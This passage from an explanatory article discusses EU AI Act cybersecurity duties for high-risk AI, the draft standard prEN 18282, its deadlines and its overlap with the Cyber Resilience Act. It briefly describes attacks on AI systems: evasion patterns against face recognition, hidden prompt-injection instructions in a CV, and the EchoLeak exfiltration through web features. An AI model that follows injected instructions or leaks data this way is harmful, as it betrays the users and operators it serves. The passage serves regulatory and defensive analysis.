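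The argument is strongest where the rest of the system can limit the harm whatever the model outputs. Examples are a payment rule that accepts only known accounts and code that calculates a score from verifiable facts. The argument is much weaker where the other parts get their information from the model. Suppose a face-recognition camera searches a crowd for a wanted person. An officer can compare each reported match with the person's photo, which catches many false alarms. But if the person wears a pattern that prevents a match, the officer has no alert to check. A second camera with the same model would probably miss the person too.

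In that case, the provider needs a resistant model or an independent source of information, and may have neither. The Joint Research Centre's warning could apply to this kind of system. The word "most" in the argument is also hard to verify, because companies seldom publish their threat models. But a provider can test the claim for any single product by replacing the model with a script that always gives the attacker's preferred output. If the system still causes no serious harm, the model does not need much resistance. Otherwise, the provider knows which output needs another safeguard.

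### The draft standard for paragraph 5

A harmonised standard would make compliance easier for providers. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one for paragraph 5, prEN 18282.

The May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out a process much like the Joint Research Centre's. The provider first describes the system's operating circumstances and the assets to be protected, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the relevant risks and selects measures. For each of the five items in paragraph 5, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. "Control" means limiting the consequences of an attack, so it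 includes many of the measures around a model. Further clauses cover what the attacker knows, when a change to the system requires new tests, and what counts as a pass. These correspond to the threat model, the test and the threshold in a usable requirement.

If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible given the state of the research, but two providers could follow the same standard and reach very different levels of protection. The draft standard also does not guarantee protection against every attack.

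The draft's definition of an adversarial example may cause problems because it covers only inputs with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A poster that covers an entire stop sign is not a small perturbation, and neither is a paragraph of hidden instructions in a CV. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, and its wider term "model evasion" would probably cover the poster, but testers should still not limit themselves to changes that people barely notice.

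The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This is a reasonable way to divide the work among standards committees, but a single attack can exploit both AI-specific and conventional weaknesses. In EchoLeak, the data left through ordinary web features, so a provider that tested only the AI-specific items could miss the second half of a similar attack.

### Status of the standards and deadlines in December 2026

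The standard, prEN 18282, is late. Its catalogue entry gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry, the stage at which national members comment on a draft, and does not list the draft as harmonised. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Two related drafts were at the same stage in May. The first part of prEN 18229, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), deals with logging. prEN 18228, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is relevant because prEN 18282 has no risk management system of its own, and its results go into the provider's general one. Since prEN 18282 supports only paragraph 5, providers also need other standards for accuracy and for robustness to accidents.

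To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual formal vote on a draft if the enquiry has a positive outcome. They then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. They call this measure exceptional and temporary. It could give providers a usable text months earlier, but the first version may contain errors that reviewers have already reported.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July, partly because the standards were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, including CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, no provider is legally bound to meet Article 15.

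Systems already on the market get further relief. If a vendor sells the first unit of its CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule spares vendors from rebuilding old products, but it may also discourage them from replacing a vulnerable model, since the replacement might count as a significant change and trigger the new duties.

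Some providers can meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software and devices. A high-risk AI system that falls under that act counts as compliant with those Article 15 requirements if it fulfils the conditions in that act's Article 12(1). This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the July amendment added it to the AI Act as Article 42(3), mainly to make it easier to find.

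The product and the manufacturer's processes must meet that law's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity must cover the requirements of Article 15. Secure passwords and prompt updates may therefore not be enough if strangers can send inputs to the model. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness to accidents, so the vendor of the CV tool would still have to show that a bad scan does not keep an applicant from getting an interview.
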